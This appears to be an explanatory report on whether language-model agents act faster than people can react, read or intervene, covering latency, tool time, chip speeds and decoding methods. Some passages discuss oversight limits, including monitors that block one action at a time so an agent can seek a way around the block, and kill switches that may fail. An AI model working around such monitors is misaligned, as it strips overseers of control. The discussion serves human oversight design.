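# Will Language-Model Agents Come to Interact at Machine Speed?

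## What would it mean for AI agents to interact at machine speed?

"Machine speed" loosely means the pace at which automated systems act on one another without a person taking part in each step. The term has a fairly firm meaning in stock trading, where algorithms decide within milliseconds and a human trader needs about a second. Language-model agents are newer and much slower, usually taking seconds to produce a single reply. Research and policy papers from 2026 nonetheless describe them as working at machine speed. Whether that description fits depends on which human ability they are compared with, because people react, read and stop things at very different speeds.

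### Tokens, agents and ecosystems

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 100-word message is roughly 130 tokens. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Training happens beforehand and sets the model's internal numbers. During inference the model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it.

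An agent is a language model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into steps: the model plans, acts with whatever tools it has (such as web search, code, or messages), observes the result, and starts again. Software around the model turns its text into actions and the outcomes back into text. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no loop. An agent's decision cycle is the time between receiving new information and acting on it.

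Two agents interact whenever one can change what the other does or knows. According to Reid and colleagues, they can do this through structured requests between programs, messages in ordinary English, or files that both read and write. With shared files, neither agent needs to address the other. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents, often with different owners, that affect one another in these ways. Such ecosystems were still sparse in mid-2026. After talking with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, Reid and colleagues concluded that organisations rarely connect their agents deliberately, and that the main exception is coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel. Consumers' agents had also begun to use companies' customer services.

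### The precedent in stock trading

Stock markets went through this change earlier, with much simpler programs. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson of the University of Miami and his co-authors published "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time" in *Scientific Reports*. They found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in stock prices between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 300 a month. To be counted, according to Gizmodo's *A new digital ecology is evolving, and humans are being left behind*, a price had to tick in the same direction at least ten times in a row and move by more than 0.8 percent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. Nearly all of these events were far smaller than the Flash Crash of May 2010, and most people in the market never noticed them.

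The researchers based the 1.5-second cut-off on human response times. According to Quartz's *What if someone told you the stock market crashed and spiked*, they reasoned that people cannot respond to events in much less than one second, and took as a benchmark the 650 milliseconds that a chess grandmaster needs to see that a king is in check. The cut-off is a little longer than these times, so the count includes some events slow enough for people to respond to. The number of events rose steeply as their duration fell below human response times. Johnson interpreted this to mean that people drop out of the market at that scale and only algorithms remain active. In the university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), he described algorithms that adopt the same behaviour, form a "cyber mob" and attack one part of the market together.

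Later work has cast more doubt on the explanation for these sudden price moves than on the count. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) examined trades and quotes of S&P 500 stocks from 2007 and 2008 for signs that crowds of fast algorithms were responsible. If a crowd of algorithms pushes a price down, the best available price should fall in many small steps; if one trader sells a large block, it should fall in one big step. Among the 5,529 events in the study, a single order moved the price by at least 0.5 percent in 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes. In 40 to 45 percent of cases, one large order, which a person could place, was enough to meet the whole 0.8 percent criterion.

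Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) had already suggested a similar explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. They blamed the crashes on the fragmentation of US trading across many exchanges, a rule that protects only the best quoted price on each exchange, and the aggressive use of "sweep" orders, which can run through several price levels at once. Braun and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their test. Their records give times only to the second, so they had to widen the window to two seconds and space the trades evenly within each one. But the records preserve the order of trades, and the argument about big and small steps probably depends on little else.

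So a price can collapse faster than anyone can react even when no rapid exchange between machines caused it. With language-model agents, the speed of an effect can also differ widely from the speed of the conversation behind it.

### The reaction threshold

Two agents cross the reaction threshold when a single exchange between them is over before a person could react to it:

> time for one exchange < about 1 second

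The clock starts when one agent sends its message and stops when it has the other's reply.

One second is a round figure, and people react much faster in laboratory tests of simple reaction time. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) defines this as the minimal time a person needs to respond to a stimulus. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton measured less than 190 milliseconds in young subjects. More recent values are higher, partly because of delays in the computers used for measurement. *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* cites a range of 231 to 397 milliseconds. In all these tests, however, the subject knows that a signal is coming and has one response ready. Somebody watching two agents negotiate has to understand a message before responding, which is closer to the grandmaster's task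 than to Galton's test. Even the one-second figure assumes an expert watching the screen, and few supervisors of software work like that.

### The reading threshold

Agents cross the reading threshold when they produce messages faster than the people responsible for them can read:

> agents × messages per minute × words per message > readers × reading speed

Each agent's messages per minute and the words in each message can stay modest, because the number of agents multiplies them.

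The best estimate of reading speed comes from Brysbaert (2019), *How many words do we read per minute?*, a meta-analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults who read English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, and most fall between 175 and 300. Textbooks had long repeated a norm of 300, based largely on short passages and easy material. At 238 words a minute, a model that writes without pause needs to produce only a little over five tokens a second to occupy one reader completely.

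A supervisor who scans agents' messages for warning words might cover two or three times as much text as one who reads them, but would miss a mistake phrased in ordinary language. The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that readers have five gears, including 138 words a minute for memorising, 200 for learning, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning a page for particular words. Brysbaert finds no evidence for separate gears beyond the split between reading and scanning. Checking whether an agent took the right step is more like learning than leisure reading, and it also takes time to think, so 238 words a minute is, if anything, too high an estimate of a reviewer's speed.

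Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for nearly the same condition, in which agents decide or act faster than the people nominally overseeing them can scrutinise. They count decisions, while the formula above counts words. Counting decisions is better for agents that mostly edit files or move money.

Crossing the reading threshold does no damage by itself. Most server logs go unread, and an organisation can sample its agents' messages or have another model flag unusual ones. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing finished outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that tests before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. If so, people have to supervise the agent while it runs, and a backlog of unread messages means they are doing so late or not at all. The argument is weaker where software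 can check the result, as with code that must pass a set of tests.

### The intervention threshold

Agents cross the intervention threshold when the effects of what they do are complete before people can notice, decide and stop them:

> time to harm < time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

Time to harm is the time from the first wrong action until nobody can undo the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the human response as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening; the formula here counts understanding as part of deciding. The steps can overlap, and an operator may shut a system down in response to a warning sign without knowing what has gone wrong. Late detection still does harm, because stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier damage.

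*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies track "time-to-review-and-patch", which is how long human staff take to act on a problem that an automated monitor has correctly flagged. The agents keep working until staff act, and the paper warns that a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences. It uses "machine speed" to describe this situation, although no exchange has to take less than a second. Because staff have to read each flag before they can intervene, the delay grows when many agents trigger flags at once.

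One response is to have machines stop the agents. Agents already run behind monitors that block actions, and in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace-research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva mention "circuit breakers" that call in a person when an agent crosses a set limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out that monitors generally block one action at a time, so the agent can still look for a way around the block. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not always work, especially when an action is irreversible, and adds that close oversight removes much of the reason for using an autonomous agent.

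These limits are real, but they don't show that automatic safeguards fail. A spending cap or a compulsory delay before a payment settles works even if nobody detects a problem. Such a rule leaves the human side of the formula unchanged but lengthens the time to harm or keeps the harm small. The people who build the surrounding system therefore partly determine the time to harm.

The time it takes to stop agents also depends on who owns them. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can switch them all off. When the agents belong to several companies, each company can stop only its own, and on the open internet there is no central authority to ask. The time to stop an agent may then include finding out who owns it.

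### A small example

Suppose a company has 50 agents handling its suppliers' invoices. Each agent takes 20 seconds to read and answer a message, so it writes three 100-word messages a minute. Two employees are responsible for reading what the agents write.

One agent enters the wrong bank account number for a supplier in a file that all the other agents use. The others read the file on their next pass and begin paying the supplier's invoices to that account. Within two minutes the money is gone, because they use an instant-payment system whose payments can't be recalled. An employee takes five minutes to notice the error, four to check it and decide what to do, and one to suspend the agents.

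| Threshold | The agents | The people | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | 20 seconds for one exchange | about 1 second to react | No |
| Reading | 50 × 3 × 100 = 15,000 words a minute | 2 × 238 = 476 words a minute | Yes |
| Intervention | 2 minutes to harm | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 minutes to detect, decide and stop | Yes |

Each exchange takes about twenty times as long as the reaction threshold allows, yet a single agent, at 300 words a minute, writes faster than the average adult reads. Following all 50 agents would take more than 60 full-time readers. Better monitoring would not save the payments either, because even with instant detection the employees would need five minutes to respond and they have only two minutes.

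Agents can cross one threshold without crossing the others. If the bank held all payments overnight, the employees would have hours to act, and the agents would cross only the reading threshold. A single agent that writes ten words a minute and deletes the only copy of a database crosses only the intervention threshold. If two agents exchange an unimportant one-word confirmation once an hour, and each exchange takes a third of a second, they cross only the reaction threshold.

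Faster chips mainly affect whether agents act faster than people can react. The number of agents mainly affects whether they produce more than people can read, and the permissions and delays around them mainly affect whether people can intervene in time. Agents may therefore cross these three thresholds years apart.

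## How long does one exchange between two language-model agents take?

Two agents that trade short messages and look nothing up need roughly one to eight seconds per exchange at 2026 output speeds. If one of them has to search the web, run a program or click through a website before it replies, the exchange can take minutes. Most agents therefore remain slower than the reaction threshold of about one second, even though they already write faster than a person can read.

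### The time budget

A message from one agent to another first crosses the network to the data centre where the second agent's model runs, and may wait there in a queue until a chip is free. The model then processes its prompt, which contains the new message, the conversation so far and the agent's instructions. Finally, it generates its output, usually starting with reasoning that is hidden from the first agent and ending with the reply.

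The stages before the writing make up the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. The rest depends on how much the model writes, how fast it writes, and whether the agent uses tools:

> time for one exchange = time to first token + (reasoning tokens + visible tokens) ÷ output speed + tool time

The first token may be a reasoning token. Tool time is the time the agent spends waiting for other programs, such as a database or a search engine. After each tool call, the model also has to read the result before it can continue, so a reply that needs three calls, one after another, includes four waits for a first token.

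Network delay is small for a single message. Data takes about 100 milliseconds to cross a continent, according to *Agentic Disconnect* (Alexander, 2026), a post for the network company Akamai. But agents often work in many steps. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends dozens of requests to its model to fix one bug. Fifty 100-millisecond trips in a row would add five seconds. InfoQ (2026) reports that these round trips became a dominant source of delay as models got faster, and that OpenAI claims keeping one connection open cuts delay by up to 40 percent.

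### Why a model reads in parallel but writes in sequence

When a model reads a prompt, it already has every token. It passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer the calculation for one token uses only the previous layer's results for that token and the ones before it. A chip can therefore process thousands of tokens at once.

Unlike reading, writing has to happen one token at a time. The model must choose the 100th token before it can calculate the 101st, because the 100th is part of the input for the 101st. A better chip can shorten each step, but the steps still have to run in order. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decode. Some decoding methods partly get around the limit by guessing several tokens ahead, and the next section covers them along with faster chips.

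Serving many agents together doesn't shorten the wait either. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a new AI processor, points out that a chip handling sixteen conversations at once writes more tokens in total, but each agent waits longer for its own. The paper gives about two milliseconds per token for a small model on a graphics processor (GPU) serving only one conversation. At that speed, a turn of 1,000 tokens takes two to three seconds, and a customer-service case of fifteen turns takes half a minute, not counting time for tools or the customer's replies.

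A person can start reading a chat reply while the model is still writing it, but an agent usually can't act on half a message. It can't call a tool until the model has written all the arguments, or send a reply until the model has finished reasoning. In the eight customer-service episodes that *Exstill* examines, reasoning made up 86 percent of the tokens the agent wrote, so most of the wait came from text that neither the customer nor any tool received.

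### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes 400 reasoning tokens and then a reply of 100 visible tokens, or about 75 words. It receives the first token after half a second and uses no tools. At 70 tokens a second the exchange takes

> 0.5 + 500 ÷ 70 = 7.6 seconds

and at 1,000 tokens a second it takes

> 0.5 + 500 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0 second.

GPT-5 generates about 65 tokens a second and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark over 1,000, according to *How OpenAI's Responses API WebSocket Revamp Accelerates Agent Workflows by 40%*, Shi's AI Notes' summary of OpenAI's engineering post.

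When two such agents negotiate, each waits for the other's message before starting its own, so ten messages take ten times as long as one. The last column shows how long a person needs to read the visible text at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute.

| | 70 tokens a second | 1,000 tokens a second | Person reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message (75 words) | 7.6 seconds | 1.0 second | 19 seconds |
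| Ten messages (750 words) | 76 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 minutes 9 seconds |

Even the slower pair negotiates about 2.5 times as fast as a person reads the messages. Someone who starts reading when the first message arrives will be on the fourth when the negotiation ends. With the faster pair, that person will be halfway through the first.

Neither pair gets below one second, and the faster pair reaches one second only because the example uses a short prompt and neither agent looks anything up. Without any reasoning, the faster agent would reply in 0.6 seconds and cross the reaction threshold, while the slower one would still need 1.9 seconds. At 70 tokens a second, an agent can write only 35 tokens in half a second, which is a sentence or two.

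Reasoning also makes it somewhat easier for a human reader to keep up, because it delays the visible text without adding to it. An agent generating 70 tokens a second would have to write about 1,200 reasoning tokens before each message to slow down to the reader's pace. That is twelve reasoning tokens for every visible one, compared with four in the example and about six in the *Exstill* episodes. The ratio is often lower in coding and research tasks. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two open models ran with reasoning switched on, it made up 46 to 68 percent of one model's output and 29 to 41 percent of the other's.

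The comparison would be much worse for a person who also wanted to check the reasoning. Reading all 500 tokens would take about a minute and a half, and the reasoning text may not be available. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex both encrypt it in their logs.

### How prompt length delays the first token

Half a second to the first token is plausible for a short prompt, but agents' prompts are often long. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how long models from OpenAI and Anthropic take to start answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each prompt contained e-book text from Project Gutenberg and an instruction to answer only "OK". Epoch AI switched reasoning off and made sure that providers had cached almost none of the text from earlier requests, so the models had to process nearly all of it.

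For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, the delay before a reply began grew faster than the prompt did. On Epoch AI's fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra 10,000 tokens add 0.14 seconds to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds to a prompt of a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they add 0.13 seconds at either length. The measurements for Claude Opus 5 were noisier but also fit a straight line. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol resembled GPT-5.6 Sol. It took 1.3 seconds to begin replying to a prompt of about 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for one of about 850,000.

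The difference probably comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design each token attends to all the tokens before it, so a prompt twice as long needs about four times as much of this work. Chips do the work in parallel, but once a prompt is long enough to keep the chip fully busy, more tokens take more time. Many newer models limit how many earlier tokens each token attends to. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic has made a similar choice, but the timings it relies on also include network and queueing delays.

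For a 50,000-token prompt, the fitted curves give a first token after roughly 0.9 seconds for Terra, the quickest of the four models in the main test, and 2.8 seconds for Opus. The faster agent in the worked example would need at least 1.4 seconds to reply to a prompt that long.

In practice agents rarely reread their whole history. The provider stores the results of earlier calculations in a cache, so the model only has to process what is new. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. In a typical step the model took 119,000 tokens from the cache, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. Overall, 95.7 percent of prompt tokens came from the cache.

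Even so, Codex needed an estimated 3.1 seconds per step to produce its first token. This estimate is the logged waiting time minus the probable time for hidden reasoning, so it includes any other unexplained delay. Measured times are a better guide. The median step took 4.9 seconds from the last input until the model finished writing.

Agents that answer each other promptly should benefit more from the cache than agents that wait for people. Zhu and colleagues found that most misses came after a person had paused to read, think and type, by which time the provider had often deleted the stored results. After a tool result, which normally arrives quickly, the cache covered 97.5 percent of the prompt.

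Running too many agents on the same hardware can undo this advantage. Yuan and colleagues tested this on one server with two GPUs. With 15 agents working on command-line tasks, 99 percent of the prompt came from the cache and each agent received 30 tokens a second. With 25 agents, the stored conversations no longer fitted into the GPUs' memory, the cached share fell to 19 percent, and each agent received only 10 tokens a second. Adding agents to a fixed amount of hardware may slow down each exchange.

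### How much time goes to tools?

In his post for Akamai, Alexander writes that processing on CPUs, the general-purpose chips that run most tools, accounts for up to 90.6 percent of the total delay in agent workloads. He names no study, but the figure matches one in *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025), which measured five systems that combine a language model with tools.

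The 90.6 percent is the highest value for one of these systems, which answers questions by searching a 305-gigabyte collection of documents. The share is so high because the system's exact search compares the question with every entry, which took six to eight seconds, while the model wrote its answer in less than half a second. For a coding agent in the same study, tools took between 44 and 79 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The 90.6 percent therefore isn't a typical share for agents, although a reader of the Akamai post might think it is.

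Other measurements of the tools' share of the time differ widely. Among the developers in Zhu and colleagues' data, tools took 59.8 percent of the time between a request and the final answer. Yuan and colleagues found only 2 to 29 percent on five sets of test tasks, with the model taking the rest. They ran Claude Code with open models on their own server, where the models wrote slowly, and that alone makes the tools' share look small. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and the surrounding software took most of the time or about as much as the model. They point out that the same application can look limited by its model or by its tools, depending on the speed of the model and the machine.

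Tool time is also uneven, which the averages don't show. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median tool call took 0.3 seconds. Calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of calls but 85 percent of tool time. For the median request, the model's work took 29 seconds and the tools 0.3 seconds. A few long calls therefore account for most of the 59.8 percent, and an agent that only checks a price or reads a file before it replies will spend nearly all its time on the model's work.

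Sometimes the tool is another agent. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent and wait for its report, which counts here as an exchange between two agents. On software tasks, Yuan and colleagues measured an average of just under a minute per subagent call with one of their models. On general research tasks with web searches, the averages ranged from 5 to 15 minutes across three configurations. These subagents complete whole assignments rather than just answer a message, but many agents now work together this way, and such exchanges are far from machine speed in the sense of reaction time.

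### Why computer-use agents are slow

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Such agents can use websites and programs that have no direct connection for machines, but they are slower as a result. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed two leading agents of that period on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to change two paragraphs to double spacing, which a person with basic computer skills should manage in under 30 seconds.

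Calls to large models took between 76 and 96 percent of the time. These calls planned the next step and then either judged the candidate plans or reflected on the result. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions such as clicks took about 1 to 3 percent. Each prompt included the history of all earlier steps, so later steps took up to three times as long as early ones. Even the best of the 16 agents compared took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as the shortest route a person could find.

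Chang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for a different agent on the same kind of tasks, with the simulated desktop taking over 70 percent of the time. Their agent didn't plan several alternatives and judge them at every step, which may explain part of the difference.

Newer agents are much faster, mainly because they take fewer steps and write less. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested 56 combinations of models and settings on 50 OSWorld tasks, all on the same infrastructure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, took about 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8 percent, against a human reference score of 72.4 percent. It often plans several clicks at once, and it finished a task in six such batches on average. At a higher reasoning setting, limiting the model to one action per reply raised its average time from 127 to 183 seconds.

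An agent that reasons more can finish sooner. Raising Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning more than doubled the number of tokens but cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds. At the low setting the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work and needed 56 steps instead of 33.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only one part of a process. Take the original time as 1 and divide it into a model share and a tool share. If the model becomes *s* times as fast and the tools stay the same, then

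> new time = tool share + model share ÷ *s*

The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

> speed-up = 1 ÷ (tool share + model share ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows without limit, the model's time approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ tool share. If tools take 60 percent of a 100-second job, even an infinitely fast model can't finish it in less than 60 seconds, so the speed-up is at most 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7 times. A realistic change from 70 to 1,000 tokens a second already gives 1.6 times, if it speeds up all of the model's work equally, so a still faster model would add little.

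The limit depends heavily on which measurement supplies the tool share:

| Work | Time in tools | Largest possible speed-up from a faster model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact document search (Raj and colleagues) | 90.6% | 1.1 times |
| Desktop agent (Chang and colleagues) | over 70% | about 1.4 times |
| Developers' coding sessions (Zhu and colleagues) | 59.8% | 1.7 times |
| General research tasks, highest value (Yuan and colleagues) | 28.7% | 3.5 times |
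| Data-analysis tasks (Yuan and colleagues) | 2–4% | 25 to 50 times |

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts run one after another and that the amount of work stays the same. With agents, the amount of work can change. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection between GPT-6 Astra and the desktop, which cut the time for processing actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. By Amdahl's law, the whole task should have become about 14 percent shorter. Instead it went from 90 seconds to 99, because screenshots now arrived before the programs had reacted to a click, and the agent spent extra steps looking again. Faster models could similarly reason longer or check more, and the exchange would then shorten by less than the law predicts.

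The same reasoning gives a minimum time for a single exchange. An agent that makes one quick lookup before it replies has to wait for a first token twice, once before the lookup and once after. With the half second per first token from the worked example and the median tool call of 0.3 seconds, these waits add up to 1.3 seconds, not counting the time to write the remaining tokens. Faster writing alone therefore can't bring such an exchange below one second.

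## How much faster can language models generate text?

At their standard price, the leading models generate about 50 to 100 tokens a second, roughly the same speed as two years earlier. Specialised chips have run large models at up to 1,000 tokens a second since late 2024, and one chip runs a small, older model at about 17,000. Much faster generation is already possible, but it costs more or comes from a weaker model.

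### Output speeds since 2024

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, sends each model a prompt of 10,000 tokens and counts the tokens per second that arrive once the reply has started. It publishes the median over the past 72 hours. In early November 2026, its *LLM Leaderboard* listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89 to 99 tokens per second, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 77 to 94, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 50 to 67, depending on the reasoning setting.

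In late 2024, the chip company Cerebras ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training), at 969 tokens a second. It advertised this as 12 times the speed of GPT-4o and 18 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which implies roughly 80 and 54 tokens a second for those two. If the vendor's multiples are reliable enough to compare with current speeds, Anthropic's leading models have become somewhat faster since then and OpenAI's have not.

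The top speeds on the leaderboard have risen more. In February 2026 the fastest model was Mercury 2, by the startup Inception, at 809 tokens a second. By November Celeris-1 reached 1,581 and Mercury 2.5 reached 1,178. Artificial Analysis lists no intelligence score for either. The fastest model with a score, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, generates 428 tokens a second and scores 14, while Gemini 4 Carbon scores 60.

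The leaderboard gives one speed per model, so it doesn't show how fast the same model can run on special hardware. The software developer Simon Willison has logged speed records for such hardware on his blog since 2024. Two of the later records come from VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

| Date | Model | Chip maker | Tokens a second | Source |
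|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras | 450 | Willison |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Cerebras | 2,000 | Willison |
| Late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Cerebras | 969 | Cerebras |
| February 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas | 17,000 | Willison |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,000, then 1,200 | Willison |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (a trillion parameters) | Cerebras | 981 | VentureBeat |
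| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |

The record for large models has stayed near 1,000 tokens a second since late 2024, while the models that reach it have become bigger and better. Llama 3.1 70B went from 450 to 2,000 tokens a second in two months. That is too little time to develop a new chip, so better software probably explains the increase.

Researchers have charted the falling price of tokens, but nobody seems to have published a comparable trend for output speed. The nearest substitute is an estimate in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI. It compares three successive generations of Nvidia GPUs and estimates that each generates text about 25 percent faster than the last at the same cost per token. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about ten generations. Larger gains have to come from a different kind of chip,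 a higher price per token or a different way of generating text.

### Why adding chips stops helping

To write one token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters from memory. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion of them, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so even if a single H100 had room for the whole model, it would need 42 milliseconds per token, which is 24 tokens a second.

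A provider can split the model across several chips, so that each reads only its share. The chips then have to combine their partial results before the next calculation can start. Erdil counts four such exchanges in each layer of the model. With 80 layers, that makes 320 exchanges per token, one after another. Each takes only microseconds, but it takes longer when more chips join in. In the simplest version of Erdil's model,

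> time per token = exchange time + parameter size ÷ (number of chips × memory speed)

For Llama 3 70B on H100s, this gives:

| Chips | Reading memory | Exchanging results | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Speed peaks at 26 chips and then falls, so a provider can't increase it further by adding more of the same hardware. In Erdil's fuller model, which uses more realistic delays, the maximum for Llama 3 70B on H100s is 152 tokens a second. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the paper that without these delays, a provider could quadruple the speed for every doubling of the cost per token.

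The simple model gives two rules of thumb. A language model four times as large runs at about half the speed, and doubling the speed requires memory that is eight times as fast. Erdil checked the first rule against the fastest commercial services on Nvidia hardware in 2024. Given 400 tokens a second for an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion, close to the speeds customers were getting. The calculations don't cover chips newer than the H100, and newer systems with faster links between chips should have a higher peak speed.

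### Chips that keep the model next to the processor

GPUs hold the parameters in separate memory chips. Some companies instead use SRAM, a faster memory that sits on the processor but takes up much more space per byte. A Groq chip reads up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100, but holds only about 230 megabytes. Llama 3 70B would fill more than 300 of them even at one byte per parameter. As the rule for memory speed predicts, Groq was only two to three times as fast as the best GPU service in Erdil's comparison.

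Cerebras uses an entire silicon wafer as one chip. According to Cerebras (2026), each wafer has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, with a combined memory speed of 21 petabytes a second. A large model needs several wafers, but Cerebras splits it between layers instead of within them, so each wafer finishes its own layers and passes only the intermediate result to the next. This avoids most of the exchanges that slow GPUs down. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running Kimi K2.6 at 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU service and 23 times the median.

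This design uses a lot of silicon. At half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least twelve wafers, not counting the memory for conversations.

The startup Taalas builds a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits of its HC1 chip. A tester for CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026) asked it for a 100-page book and received a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds. Some answers were wrong, which is normal for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Taalas had also compressed the parameters to three and six bits. The model's age may be a bigger drawback, since it dates from July 2024 and was already 19 months old when the chip appeared. Taalas planned to build a mid-sized reasoning model into a chip next, which would better test whether the method can keep up with new models.

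### Paying more for smaller batches

A GPU normally works on many requests at once, reading the model's parameters once for the whole batch, so the customers share the cost. With smaller batches, the chips exchange less data and each token arrives sooner, but fewer customers pay for the same hardware.

The price can rise very steeply near the maximum speed. For the open model DeepSeek-V3, Erdil estimates that 54 GPUs serving 247 requests together generate 116 tokens a second for each request, at $1.10 per million tokens. The maximum is 215 tokens a second, with 14 GPUs serving a single request. At Erdil's rate of $2 an hour per GPU, that request would cost about $36 per million tokens, over 30 times as much for less than twice the speed. A provider could choose a speed in between at a lower price.

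Developers now sell faster service as a separate product. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast at six times the price ($150 per million output tokens instead of $25), as Willison noted. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Smaller batches are the most likely explanation, but neither company says how its mode works.

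Erdil also estimated how much customers value speed. His model best fits the prices and speeds offered in 2024 if customers value a token about eight times as much when it arrives twice as fast. He inferred this from what providers chose to offer and did not measure demand, but it would explain why some customers pay six times the price for 2.5 times the speed.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding partly avoids the limit of generating one token at a time. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model can check them all in one pass because, as in reading, the tokens are already there. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with one it generates. The acceptance rule gives every token the same probability as if the large model had written the text alone, so quality doesn't suffer.

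Suppose the large model needs 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one needs 1 millisecond per token. The small model guesses four tokens, and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80 percent. A round takes 10 + 4 × 1 = 14 milliseconds. It always produces one token, because the large model replaces the first guess if it is wrong. It produces a second with a probability of 0.8, a third with 0.64 and a fourth with 0.51, which adds up to 2.95 tokens on average:

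> 14 ms ÷ 2.95 tokens = 4.7 ms per token

The speed rises from 100 to 211 tokens a second, but it would reach only 134 if the large model accepted half of the guesses. Guessing further ahead can also reduce the gain. With 20 guesses per round and 80 percent acceptance, the speed drops to 165 because the small model spends time on tokens that the large model discards.

In tests with pairs of Llama models, Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent. At 80 percent, he estimates that Llama 3.1 405B would run roughly twice as fast for about the same cost per token. Speculative decoding is one of the few ways to gain speed without giving up quality or paying much more, but providers already use it, so today's speeds include much of the gain. DeepSeek supplies an optional speculative module with its V4 Pro model, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, and vLLM, an open-source project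 for running models, publishes methods for training the small guessing models.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes many tokens in parallel. It starts with a row of blanks, fills in some of them, and processes the whole text again before filling in more. In an explanation Willison quotes, each pass finalizes a tenth of the positions, so the text is complete after ten passes. An ordinary model needs 500 passes to write 500 tokens. Each pass of a diffusion model takes more computation because it covers the whole text, but a chip can do that computation in parallel.

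Inception released its first Mercury model in February 2025. Three months later, Google showed an experimental model called Gemini Diffusion, which Willison recorded at 857 tokens a second. Google compared its quality with that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, and then announced nothing more about it for a year. In June 2026, Google released DiffusionGemma, whose parameters anyone can download. In Willison's test, it generated 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or at least 500 a second.

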